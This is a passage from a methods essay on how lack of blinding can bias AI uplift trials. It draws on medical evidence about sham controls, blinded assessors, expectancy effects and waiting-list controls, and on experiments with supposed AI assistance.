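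Errors in classifying trials as blinded or unblinded also hide the distortion. Many reports don't say who was blinded, and patients in a supposedly blinded trial may guess their treatment, so the two sets of trials differ less in actual blinding than their classification implies. The estimates can also be sensitive to which trials are included. When Moustgaard and colleagues left out trials whose blinding was unclear, their ratio for patient-reported outcomes moved from 0.91 to 1.10.

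Another possible explanation is the mix of outcomes. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) pooled four between-trial studies that combined objective and subjective outcomes, and found a ratio of 1.01 for unblinded assessors. Including deaths and laboratory readings would dilute any bias in judgment. But this can't be the whole explanation, because MetaBLIND also found a ratio of 1.01 for assessors when it analyzed only subjective outcomes.

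Much of the disagreement about the effect of blinding assessors comes from imprecise estimates. MetaBLIND's interval is 0.86 to 1.18 and the interval from the 21 within-trial comparisons is 0.43 to 0.96, so a true average of about 0.9 would fit both. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies and found similar ratios for assessors, 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) from within-trial comparisons and 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) from between-trial comparisons, but it rated nearly all the studies at high or probably high risk of bias.

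For patient-reported outcomes the intervals do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The treatments studied may explain more of it. Two of the 12 within-trial comparisons tested something other than acupuncture, namely echinacea for colds and distant healing for chronic fatigue. Their pooled exaggeration was only 0.17 standard deviations (−0.07 to 0.41), equivalent to a ratio of about 0.73, well inside MetaBLIND's interval. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest that patients expected little of these two treatments, whereas acupuncture involves needles and repeated close contact with a practitioner. If the bias grows with people's expectations, the bias from using a famous AI system may be closer to acupuncture's than to echinacea's. This is a guess, since nobody has tested it in an uplift trial.

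### What sham operations revealed

Surgeons can sometimes blind patients by performing a sham operation. In earlier studies of arthroscopic surgery for knee osteoarthritis, which had no control group, about half of patients reported relief. *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee* (Moseley et al., 2002) randomly assigned 180 patients to have the joint washed out, to have damaged tissue removed as well, or to have a sham operation with only skin incisions. Two years later, average pain on a 100-point scale was 53.7 after washing, 51.4 after tissue removal and 51.6 after the sham.

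Trials of coronary stents, small tubes that hold a narrowed heart artery open, are closer to uplift trials because their main measurements include treadmill performance. In *Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)* (2018), Al-Lamee and colleagues sedated 200 patients with chest pain from a narrowed artery, then gave 105 a stent and 95 a sham procedure. Six weeks later, exercise time had risen by 28.4 seconds in the stent group and 11.8 seconds in the sham group, a difference of 16.6 seconds (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 42.0).

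An open-label trial from 1992 found a much larger difference. In *A Comparison of Angioplasty with Medical Therapy in the Treatment of Single-Vessel Coronary Artery Disease*, Parisi and colleagues compared patients whose arteries were widened with a balloon to patients who received only drugs. Exercise time rose by 2.1 minutes after the balloon procedure and by half a minute on drugs, a gap of 96 seconds. We can't attribute the whole difference between 96 and 17 seconds to blinding, because the two trials took place some 25 years apart with different devices, drugs and patients.

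Some benefits remain when a trial uses a sham control. In ORBITA-2, which Rajkumar and colleagues published in 2023 as *A Placebo-Controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina*, 301 patients stopped taking their angina drugs before having a stent or a sham procedure. After 12 weeks, the stent group had less angina than the sham group and exercised 59.5 seconds longer (95% CI 16.0 to 103.0).

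None of the three sham trials had a group that knew it was untreated, so none measures the bias directly. They measure the effect of the procedure beyond the experience of having it, and an uplift trial cannot make that comparison.

### Measured outcomes that depend on effort

Medical researchers usually call an outcome objective if it does not depend on an observer's judgment. Such an outcome can still depend on the participant's effort. For example, a patient's willingness to keep going affects their time on a treadmill, although an observer has little influence over it. Using that definition, MetaBLIND gave its lowest subjectivity score to a lung test that measures how much air a person can blow out in one second, even though the result also depends on how hard the person blows.

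Uplift trials have to consider the participant's effort as well as the judge's opinion. In hacking exercises, for instance, organisers often hide a piece of text called a flag on the target computer, and participants submit it to prove they got in. The judge's opinion can hardly affect this result, but effort still can, because a participant who gives up early won't find the flag.

| Outcome | Can a judge's opinion change the record? | Can the participant's effort change the result? |
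|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | Hardly | Usually little |
| Wound healing, as judged by a clinician | Yes | Usually little |
| Time on a treadmill | Hardly | Yes |
| Written plan, as graded by an expert | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory sample measured against a fixed threshold | Hardly | Yes |
| Captured flag | Hardly | Yes |

The rows on uplift trials are inferences, because none of the medical studies examined such tasks. Blinding the assessor protects the measurement from bias, but it doesn't stop participants from putting in less effort. Someone who abandons a cell culture after the third failure has really failed, and a blinded assessor will correctly record that.

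This limits how much MetaBLIND can reassure uplift researchers. In 63 of the 95 trials behind its estimate of 0.98, the outcomes were deaths, major illnesses such as heart attacks, or combinations of these. Disappointed patients can do little about most such events in the short run, whereas a disappointed novice in a laboratory can stop troubleshooting and may have many chances to do so over eight weeks.

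An acupuncture trial with 560 osteoarthritis patients provides direct evidence. Blinded observers timed how quickly patients could get up and walk. According to Hróbjartsson and colleagues, the blinded and unblinded comparisons differed by only 0.02 standard deviations (estimate −0.02, interval −0.22 to 0.18). Patients who knew they had received no acupuncture evidently did not slow down much. But this is a single trial, and a test that lasts seconds demands far less persistence than weeks of laboratory work. The interval also allows an exaggeration of 0.22 standard deviations, which would make the hypothetical AI arm's 30% look like 39%.

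Evidence on drug side effects also suggests that a lack of blinding can distort objective outcomes. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compares 82 trials and finds lower odds ratios for harm where participants were unblinded. The ratio of unblinded to blinded odds ratios was 0.69 for objective outcomes and 0.66 for subjective ones. If biased reporting were the only cause, the objective outcomes should have shifted less. Patients may have behaved differently when they knew their treatment, or the trials may have differed in other ways, and a between-trial study can't distinguish these explanations.

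Pitre and colleagues argue that an open-label trial has a low risk of performance bias if patients cannot get other effective treatments, or if the protocol strictly controls those treatments in both arms. Active Site roughly met this condition during sessions by blocking websites and banning technical help. Meeting it gives less reassurance in an uplift trial than in a drug trial, because control participants can change their results without outside help, by working harder or giving up.

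How well the medical evidence applies to uplift trials therefore depends on the outcome being measured. It applies fairly directly to graded plans, such as those in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4. A grader who knows which arm a plan came from is much like an unblinded clinician judging a wound, and researchers can usually prevent this by hiding the arm from graders. The evidence on patient-reported outcomes applies best to participants' ratings of themselves. In the first week at Active Site, participants in the AI arm rated their own performance about half a standard deviation higher than control participants rated theirs. That is close to the 0.56 in the patient-blinding trials, so knowing their arm could have produced the gap even if performance did not differ.

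For measured results that depend on effort, MetaBLIND's interval of 0.69 to 1.39 gives a rough test of how sensitive a finding is to a lack of blinding. Suppose AI access did nothing for cell culture at Active Site, and both arms would have succeeded at the control arm's rate of 55.3%. A bias of 0.69 would raise the AI arm's apparent rate to about 64%, two thirds of the way to the observed 68.8%. A bias of 0.98 would add only half a point. A bias of 1.39 would run the other way and hide about eight points of real benefit.

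These figures do not justify correcting the result. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using their averages to correct for unblinded assessors or patients, because the bias varied so much between trials. In the assessor study, the ratios for individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Performance on an uplift trial's tasks also depends on persistence far more than most of the outcomes behind those averages do, so even the range of 0.69 to 1.39 may be too narrow.

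## Who can still be blinded, and how?

Participants in an uplift trial know which arm they are in, but most of the other people involved don't have to. Medicine has a standard design for this, called PROBE (prospective, randomised, open treatment, blinded endpoint), which the hypertension researchers Lennart Hansson, Thomas Hedner and Björn Dahlöf proposed in 1992. Patients and their doctors know which treatment is given, but it is hidden from the people who judge the outcome. *Low-dose spironolactone and cardiovascular outcomes in moderate stage chronic kidney disease*, the report of one such trial, lists the design's advantages as lower cost and similarity to ordinary care.

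### Weak points of the blinded-endpoint design

Assessors sometimes work out the treatment anyway. Van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Blinding of outcome assessors and its association with outcome*, studied a stroke trial that compared a clot-dissolving drug alone with the drug plus a procedure inside the blocked artery. After 90 days, assessors who had not treated the patients rated each patient's disability, then guessed which group the patient was in. The patients had instructions not to discuss their treatment. The assessors guessed correctly for 267 of 459 patients (58%), compared with 50% expected by chance. They were right in 24 of the 28 cases where they felt very sure, but in only 53% of the 326 where they did not feel sure. In a few cases, they had apparently learned or inferred the treatment. Van der Ende and colleagues suggest using central assessors, because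 those at the patient's own hospital can hear about the treatment by accident.

Blinded judges also see only what unblinded people send them. In ENOS, a stroke trial of nitric oxide, blinded reviewers checked the serious adverse events that investigators reported, but the investigators knew each patient's treatment and could have reported events selectively. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial’s safety results* points out that such a review can remove events but cannot add missed ones. Reviewers could also check cases that a computer flags as suspicious.

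Blinding the assessors does little good if the outcome is a decision by someone who knows which arm the participant is in. *Middle meningeal artery embolization for chronic subdural hematoma* compares four open trials of a treatment for bleeding around the brain. In one trial, the outcome was repeat surgery, and the treating team, who knew each patient's assignment, decided when to operate again. They might have held back on patients who received the new treatment because they trusted it, or operated sooner because they were watching those patients more closely. Another trial avoided this problem by having an independent blinded committee judge brain scans.

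### Recruiters and staff

Recruiters who can predict the next assignment can steer particular people or tasks into the AI or control condition. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), ten of the 57 novices alternated between the two conditions from one task to the next, so anyone handing out the problems could have known which condition came next. A random order held by someone outside the study team would prevent this. When volunteers join one at a time, recruiters should also not know the block size, a precaution included in the protocol *Tirofiban with sequential dual antiplatelet therapy in mild acute ischemic stroke (TiMIS)*. Assigning everyone in a single batch, as Active Site did, avoids the problem.

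Staff who run the sessions usually learn which arm a participant is in, because they see participants' screens or answer questions about the chatbot. A separate help desk for AI problems can keep some staff from finding out. For those who do know, a script can set what help they may give, and a log of every contact lets analysts check whether one arm got more help.

Researchers can also limit what staff know about the task. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the people who collected the data saw no results until collection ended. They also had no access to the answers, except for two public question sets, so they could not have passed the others on. In a laboratory, coding the samples, as Active Site did, keeps staff who know a participant from recognising that person's work.

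Staff in an uplift trial make decisions that can affect the result, such as whether a participant gets another attempt after an equipment fault. The protocol should define a fault in advance, and someone who doesn't know which arm the participant is in should apply the definition using the equipment's records.

### Exclusions and analysis

The people who decide which participants to exclude from an analysis for serious rule-breaking can be blinded to study arm. At Active Site, Hong and colleagues gave this decision to an independent three-person committee that did not know which arm each participant was in. The committee used attendance logs and task completion times, which reveal little about who had AI. Evidence of cheating is harder to mask, because a report of forbidden chatbot use almost always means the participant was in the control arm.

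The simplest protection is to leave little to judgment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers specify in advance which violations lead to exclusion and have blinded reviewers apply the rules. If a case needs interpretation, someone outside the committee can first remove details that identify the arm. The protocol *Propranolol for familial cerebral cavernous malformation (Treat_CCM)* has trained staff do this with medical records.

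Researchers also have to look equally hard for violations in both arms. If staff watch only the control arm, only control participants will face exclusion, and a blinded committee can't correct that. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* found that some trials review only the events staff report, some also review a further sample, and some review every participant. With one or two hundred participants, reviewing everyone is probably feasible.

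Analysts can work with arms labelled X and Y while someone else keeps the key. They can still tell which arm is which if the data show how many prompts each person sent, or if the arms differ in size and the sizes are public. A data manager should therefore hold back usage logs and answers to survey questions about AI until the main analysis code is final. Even without this information, a large gap in success rates would suggest which arm had AI. To avoid this, analysts can write and test their code on data with randomly shuffled labels, then run it on the correctly labelled data.

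### Traces of AI in written answers

A laboratory sample usually looks the same whether or not the participant had access to AI, but a written plan may look different. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from the AI arm were about 38 words longer on average, were more likely to contain step-by-step lists (by 22 percentage points), and used connecting words such as "therefore" more often. They concluded that many answers contained text from the models, not just ideas.

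The style of AI-assisted answers can distort grades in two ways. A grader who recognises AI text may mark it more generously or more harshly, which is detection bias. A grader who never thinks about the arms may still reward length and tidy lists, which favours the AI arm. Removing names and arm labels prevents neither problem. Hiring an outside firm, as Anthropic did with Deloitte, keeps graders away from participants but doesn't prevent these problems either. Better presentation would be part of the uplift in a trial of report writing, but a misuse trial is concerned with whether the plan would work.

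Studies of how well people recognise AI text give very different results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-descriptions only 50–52% of the time. It also cites evidence that training raises accuracy to only about 55%. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which peer reviewers did not significantly beat chance when judging who wrote research abstracts. By contrast, expert annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) averaged 87.6% accuracy over about 9,000 examples.

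Much of the difference probably comes from experience with AI. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) found that frequent users detected AI text very accurately without training, using clues such as vocabulary, originality and tone. According to *Beyond Detection* (2026), the majority vote of five such readers was wrong about only one of 300 articles. Paraphrasing the text or prompting the model to sound human did not fool them.

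Many experts who grade plans probably use AI regularly now, so researchers should assume that they will recognise unedited AI prose. They may be worse at detecting AI use in answers from a trial, because participants mix the model's words with their own, and some only ask it questions and write everything themselves.

### Masking the text, and what it costs

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends removing metadata, shuffling the order of the answers and using graders who have no other role in the trial. These steps take little effort, but they don't change the answers' prose. Researchers can go further in several ways.

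**Structured answer forms** remove most of the style from participants' work before anyone grades it. Some of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used removed the most, by asking participants to pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Someone ticking boxes at random would get the whole set right 1 time in 16 with four statements and 1 time in 1,024 with ten. The researchers also gave partial credit based on how many ticks a participant would have to add or remove to correct the answer.

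The drawback is that novices can learn from the form what a good answer should cover. This could help the control arm more, because the AI arm can get the same outline from a chatbot, and so reduce the measured uplift. Something similar may have happened in one of the study's longer tasks, where both arms received a key research paper. The control arm averaged 0.58 and the AI arm 0.53, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the AI arm's advantage in finding it. Other faults affected that task, including a missing part of the instructions. A form with a few broad headings reveals less about the answer than one with a box for every step, but it hides less of the style.

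**Rewriting** puts every answer into the same format and roughly the same style. The editor must rewrite both arms' answers, since rewriting only the AI arm's would create a new difference. Rewriting may still help even though paraphrasing did not fool experienced readers, because those readers were comparing paraphrased AI text with human text, whereas in a trial both would pass through the same editor. Differences in content, such as how complete an answer is, would remain.

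An editor who rewrites participants' work may also improve it. Turning a vague sentence into a clear instruction may supply a fact the participant didn't know, and the weaker arm probably has more vague sentences. A second person should therefore compare a sample of originals with the rewritten versions and count the facts added or lost. An AI model could do the rewriting cheaply, but it might correct errors unasked or refuse to handle dangerous material.

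Graders can score facts instead of prose by using a checklist of what a workable plan must include. This limits the reward for fluent writing, but experts have to write the checklist, and it can miss a sound approach they didn't foresee. Longer answers also have more chances to match an item, just as some Active Site participants earned undue credit by ordering widely. Deducting points for errors in an answer reduces that advantage.

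**AI graders** can mark thousands of answers without being told which arm each came from, but style can still affect their marks. Saito and colleagues (2023, cited in Zhang and colleagues) found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than humans did. Zhang and colleagues used "condition-blind" AI annotators to classify participants' behaviour and feelings. Participants in the AI arm were asked to write about how they had used the models, so any of those reflections that the annotators read would have revealed the arm. Before relying on an AI grader, researchers should compare its marks with those of blinded experts in each arm as well as overall.

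For a trial of written plans, a short form and a checklist with deductions seem the best combination, with human experts resolving unclear cases. Rewriting makes more sense when the task has to stay open-ended.

### Asking graders to guess the arm

Most randomised trials never measure how well their blinding worked, according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*. Researchers can test it by asking graders which arm they think each plan came from. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, explain an index that Bang and two co-authors introduced in 2004, which treats each arm separately:

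Bang's index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers, including "undecided"

Suppose graders read 50 plans from the AI arm and guess the arm correctly for 30, incorrectly for 10 and can't decide for the other 10. The index is (30 − 10)/50 = 0.4. A value of 0 means right and wrong guesses balance, 1 means every guess was right, and −1 means every guess was wrong. Rough cut-offs for successful blinding are 0.2 or, less strictly, 0.3, so 0.4 suggests a problem. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.62, and Muñoz Laguna and colleagues advise paying more attention to such intervals than to cut-offs.

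The result for one arm alone can mislead, because graders who suspect AI use in every plan will be right about most of the AI arm. In the table, the index for the AI arm stays at 0.4 while the guesses about 50 control plans vary.

| Control plans: right, wrong, undecided | Index, control arm | Sum of both arms | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 10, 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Graders can often tell the arms apart |
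| 20, 20, 10 | 0 | 0.4 | Graders can sometimes tell the arms apart |
| 10, 30, 10 | −0.4 | 0 | Graders suspect AI equally often in both arms |

Muñoz Laguna and colleagues also calculate the index for a trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial readings by an AI system or by sonographers. It was 0.07 for the AI readings and 0.09 for the sonographers' readings. Evidently, experts can struggle to recognise AI work when the output leaves little room for style.

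Researchers disagree about whether to let graders answer "undecided". Van der Ende and colleagues advise against it, because "I do not know" is the socially correct answer and makes the results hard to interpret. *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* reports a trial in which participants had to choose an answer at two points and their reasons were recorded. Making graders choose and then asking how sure they are, as in the stroke trial, still records their doubt.

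### When a correct guess reflects a real effect

Graders may guess correctly because AI access improved the work. In the running example, 30 of 100 people succeed with AI and 20 of 100 without it. A grader who has no clue about the arms but believes that AI helps would guess "AI" for every success and "control" for every failure. That grader would be right about 30 people in the AI arm and 80 in the control arm, or 55% overall. The index would be −0.4 for the AI arm and 0.6 for the control arm, a sum of 0.2, even though no information about the arms has leaked to the grader.

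The stroke assessors may have reasoned the same way. They based about 60% of their guesses on improvement in the patient's symptoms. Correct guesses were associated with better outcomes in the treated group and worse outcomes in the control group. Knowing the treatment could have biased the ratings, or the ratings could have prompted the guesses, and van der Ende and colleagues say they cannot tell which happened.

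They recommend asking graders to guess whether a participant had AI, both before and after the assessment. With written plans, graders could make the first guess after a quick look at the page. Asking early might make them look for signs of AI while scoring, so a separate panel could make the guesses instead. It also helps to ask for the reason behind each guess, because "it had the usual bullet points" suggests that the plan's style revealed the use of AI, while "it was a good plan" may not.

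Researchers can also compare guesses about plans of similar quality. The imaginary grader would guess "control" for every failed plan, so the index would be −1 for failed plans in the AI arm and 1 for those in the control arm, and the two would sum to zero. If real graders can tell the arms apart among failed plans, they must be using something other than success, such as style or smaller differences in quality.

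A grader can recognise AI text and still mark it fairly, so a leak does not prove that the grades were biased. A more direct check is to have a second group of graders score rewritten versions of a random sample from both arms. If the AI arm's lead stays about the same, recognisable style probably had little effect on the original grades. If the lead shrinks, either style had inflated those grades or the rewriting removed something of value. The comparison of facts added and lost can help show which.

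## What do people do differently when they know their group?

Blinding the graders does not change what participants do, so participants' knowledge of their group can still affect the result. Those in the AI arm may perform differently because they expect the tool to help (expectancy effects). Those in the control arm may try less hard because they resent missing out (resentful demoralisation), or try harder to compete with the AI arm (compensatory rivalry). They may also put off their efforts until they can have the tool themselves, as some patients on waiting lists seem to do.

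### Adding up the effects

Suppose 20% of people would complete a task without AI if nobody had ever offered it to them. Using AI raises their success rate by 8 percentage points if they have no particular hopes for it. Confidence in the tool raises the AI arm's rate by another 3 points, and disappointment lowers the control arm's rate by 4. The AI arm then succeeds 31% of the time and the control arm 16%.

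observed difference = tool effect + expectancy in the AI arm − expectancy in the control arm

15 points = 8 + 3 − (−4)

The effect of access is 11 points, measured against people working without AI who had not been denied it. This effect includes the AI arm's confidence but not the control arm's disappointment. The other 4 points in the trial's result exist only because control participants lost a random draw. Their disappointment also raises the risk ratio from 1.55 to 1.94. Rivalry would instead make the trial underestimate the effect. If competing with the AI arm raised the control arm's success rate to 24%, the trial would show a difference of only 7 points.

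Some of the AI arm's confidence may be pleasure at being assigned to it, which would disappear outside the trial. For a decision about safeguards, though, a little of the control arm's discouragement could be realistic, because a developer's safeguards deny AI to some would-be attackers, who may give up or look for another model.

### Experiments with an AI that was not there

Researchers in human-computer interaction have estimated the effect of expectation by telling people that an AI was helping them when none was. Participants can believe this because the supposed AI works in the background, for example by adjusting a task's difficulty. These experiments therefore measure how people perform when they have no AI but think they do, which uplift trials cannot measure.

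In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people online word puzzles that never adapted to them. In the first experiment, they told one group that the puzzles would adapt to their errors, another that an AI would adapt the puzzles to stress detected through a webcam, and a third that nothing would adapt. In the second, each person solved puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam AI.

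Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, had people identify letters that flashed on a screen while an AI supposedly used electrodes to match the pace to their stress. They told about half the participants that the system improved performance and the rest that it worsened it. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave students the same ordinary computer mouse three times, describing it once as a plain mouse, once as a mouse with AI that predicted cursor movements, and once as a mouse with AI that used signals from the body.

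| Task | People analysed | Expected performance | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles, one condition per person | 255 | Higher with supposed adaptation to errors; no clear change with the webcam AI | 70.6% correct without, 71.1% with adaptation to errors, 67.6% with the webcam AI |
| Word puzzles, both conditions per person | 75 | 21.1 of 40 puzzles without, 24.4 with | 60.8% correct without, 61.2% with |
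| Identifying letters | 64 (58 for performance) | 130 of 200 letters without, 142 with (estimates before and after the task combined) | 89.4% correct and 611 milliseconds without, 90.1% and 604 with |
| Pointing with a mouse | 28 | 3.6 out of 7 without, 5.6 with either supposed AI | 5.54 bits per second without, 5.57 and 5.60 with |

Expectations usually rose, but performance hardly changed. The only clear gain was in the letter task, where people responded about 1% faster. Practice alone made them 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of that experiment, more than three times the effect of the supposed AI. The mouse study had only 28 people and could not reliably detect an effect smaller than medium-sized, so it does not contradict this result. Robin Welsch, who worked on both the puzzle and letter studies, concluded in Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts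 your performance* that many studies "may have been skewed in favor of AI systems". That is plausible for studies that ask users how well a system works, but the shifts in these experiments are too small to support it for studies that measure performance.

But these results do not rule out the 3-point difference in the model. In the first puzzle experiment, the group that believed in adaptation to errors did 0.5 points better than the group without that belief, and the published standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about −3.9 to 4.9. The tasks also gave people little opportunity to persist, since each puzzle had a 45-second limit and each letter appeared for a twentieth of a second. In a laboratory trial, a confident person can repeat a failed procedure for weeks. RAND has also suggested that AI access may increase motivation.

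An experiment with real chatbots more closely resembles the AI arm of an uplift trial. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six language models on an image, a job application message and some humorous acronyms. Before they started, a web page described their model either accurately or as a better or worse model. On the acronym task, people who thought they had a better model sent more and shorter messages, and their submissions stayed closer to the model's own wording. People who thought they had a worse model collaborated with it more.

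The quality of the work rose by 0.44 standard deviations for each step up in the actual model's capability. It rose by 0.14 for each step higher the page described the model relative to its true capability, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.276). But that P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.39, so the description could have mattered nearly as much as the model. Small differences were also hard to detect because the grades were noisy. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated only weakly with those of human raters, who also agreed only weakly with one another.

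Morabito and colleagues also found that changes in people's opinion of the model were related to whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt, but not to how well they had performed. Participants' ratings therefore can't replace measurements of uplift. In a METR study, software developers likewise felt faster with AI but worked more slowly.

Expectation can also change what people attempt. Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking* describes an experiment in which 27 people took greater risks in a card game because they believed an AI-controlled device was enhancing their abilities. In an uplift trial, a participant with AI might similarly choose a more ambitious method and fail where a simpler one would have worked, so the expectancy term for the AI arm could be negative.

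### Disappointment and rivalry in the control arm

Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell described both reactions in *Quasi-Experimentation*, their 1979 textbook on research design. Compensatory rivalry is also called the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill and died. Gary Saretsky gave it that name in 1972, when he examined a US government experiment that paid private companies to teach schoolchildren. Pupils in the comparison classes made unusually large gains that year, perhaps because their teachers saw the companies as a threat to their jobs. A trial that pits skilled hackers or biologists against people with AI could provoke a similar response.

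Saretsky could suspect rivalry because he knew how similar classes had done in earlier years. An uplift trial usually has no such record, so researchers can't tell whether a control arm did well because its participants tried unusually hard or because they were capable.

Participants in psychedelic drug trials can be disappointed when they realise they received the placebo. They are not supposed to know whether they took the drug or the placebo, but the drug's effects often make it obvious, a problem known as functional unblinding. In *Meditating on psychedelics*, a trial of DMT and harmine at a meditation retreat, 90% of the drug group and 75% of the placebo group guessed their assignment correctly. The drug group rated their satisfaction with their assignment at an average of 9.2 out of 10, compared with 6.4 for the placebo group. The guide *Practical considerations in the establishment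 of psychedelic research programs* reports that some participants who recognise the placebo are so disappointed that they drop out.

Smaller doses are harder to recognise. In *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception*, participants identified a 20-microgram dose of LSD in 61% of sessions but a 10-microgram dose in only 38%, close to the 33% expected by chance. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* cites a 2026 review of 112 psychedelic trials, fewer than a third of which assessed whether blinding had worked. It also describes an attempt at a fairer comparison, between psychedelic trials and antidepressant trials in which patients knew they were getting the drug. The two kinds of treatment did not differ significantly in their effect on depression. Knowledge of the treatment may therefore account for some of the apparent advantage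 of psychedelics, although the trials also differed in their patients and in how intensive the treatment was.

In *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*, Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023) propose a statistical correction called the correct guess rate curve. It uses data from an imperfectly blinded trial to estimate what a perfectly blinded one would have found. Like Stensrud and colleagues' method for vaccines, it needs some participants who guess wrong, so it cannot work in an uplift trial. In *Expectancy in placebo-controlled trials of psychedelics*, Butler, Jelen and Rucker (2022) argue that unblinding probably inflates the measured benefit of these drugs a great deal, but should not automatically keep a drug from approval, because many other treatments have the same problem.

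Satisfaction scores measure how people feel but don't show how hard they work. According to *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption*, a protocol for an experiment on this question, researchers have long worried about disappointment among control participants but know little about how it affects their behavior.

Control participants might also work less because they have come to rely on AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 349 people worked on 11 fraction problems with help from GPT-5, then three more without it. Another 318 people worked on all 14 alone. On the last three problems, the people who had used GPT-5 persisted less and did worse. A control participant who uses AI every day may be affected in the same way, even if they don't resent being in the control arm. So would any regular user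 who lost access, so this part of the control arm's shortfall is not purely a product of the trial.

### Putting off the effort

Psychotherapy researchers often compare treated patients with people on a waiting list, who get the same treatment after the trial. Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, tested whether waiting itself changes behaviour. They sent 185 problem drinkers the same kind of personalised feedback on their drinking. They told a random half that the feedback was the treatment, and the other half that it was just some information to have while they waited four weeks for the treatment.

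Four weeks later, 28% of those who thought they had received the treatment were drinking within Canadian guidelines, compared with 14% of those who thought they were waiting for it. Cunningham and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and the three measures they had planned showed no overall difference. The gap was concentrated among people who were already taking steps to drink less, who had about 15 drinks a week if they thought they had been treated and about 21 if they thought they were waiting. People who were less ready to change drank about the same amount in both groups.

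This pattern suggests that being told to wait interrupts efforts people have already begun. They may take the instruction literally or resent the delay, and the experiment could not show which. *The Other Side of the Coin*, a discussion of harmful expectations in psychotherapy, adds that patients may give up their own ways of coping while they wait for something better.

*Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (Furukawa, Noma and colleagues, 2014) compared waiting lists with other control conditions by combining 49 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, with 2,730 participants. It used network meta-analysis, which can compare two conditions that few trials test against each other. For example, if therapy beats a waiting list by more than it beats no treatment, people who got no treatment probably did better than people who waited. The odds of improving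 were 2.9 times as high with no treatment as on a waiting list (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.7).

That estimate is fragile. The difference was no longer significant when Furukawa and colleagues tried to adjust for unpublished trials, and only a quarter of the trials had a low risk of bias, according to National Elf Service's *It's all in the control group*. In *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials*, Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues (2021) repeated the analysis with 123 trials and 12,596 participants and found a lower but more precise ratio of 1.93 (1.30 to 2.86). If 20% of people improved on a waiting list, that ratio would mean about 33% improved with no treatment.

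The type of control was not randomly assigned across trials, so differences between the trials' patients may explain part of the gap. People who know they will get no treatment may also look for help elsewhere. Still, the larger analysis and the drinking experiment together make it likely that a waiting list can exaggerate a treatment's benefit.

*Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* distinguishes waiting-list controls, who expect treatment later, from no-treatment controls, who expect none during the study. The control arm of an uplift trial is normally a no-treatment control, but it becomes more like a waiting list if researchers promise control participants the AI system afterwards, as some psychedelic trials promise the drug to reduce disappointment. The promise may keep people from dropping out, but it also gives them a reason to save their effort for later.

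### When the effects do not simply add

In the model, the step from 15 points to 11 holds whether or not the effects are additive, because it reflects only the control arm's change from 20% to 16%, whatever produced the AI arm's 31%. Dividing the 11 points into 8 for the tool and 3 for confidence requires additivity.

Suppose confident people ask the tool more questions and get good answers, so that the AI arm reaches 36%. The tool then adds 8 points for people who expect nothing of it (28% compared with 20%) and 13 for people who believe in it (36% compared with 23%). We have no reason to prefer either figure as the effect of the tool alone. The drinking experiment has the same weakness, since people who thought the feedback was a treatment may have read it more carefully.

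Researchers also can't apply one trial's correction to another, because the effect of discouragement depends on the task. If only 3% of people would succeed at a task without AI, discouragement can't lower the control arm's success rate by 4 percentage points. On a task with many steps, the effects of a small loss of persistence accumulate. Someone with an 80% chance of completing each of five steps has a 33% chance of completing them all, and reducing the chance per step to 75% lowers the chance of completing all five to 24%. Discouragement might even raise the control arm's success rate, if resentful participants use a forbidden chatbot.

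### Measuring expectations

Researchers could measure the control arm's reaction most directly by borrowing the design of the drinking experiment. They would give two randomly assigned groups the same internet access and tell only one of them that other participants have AI. Any difference in their results would come from knowing about the AI arm. Because this withholds information from volunteers, researchers would need ethical approval and would have to explain the design to participants afterwards. They would also need more than 1,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 16%, which is far too many for a laboratory trial but feasible for a short online task.

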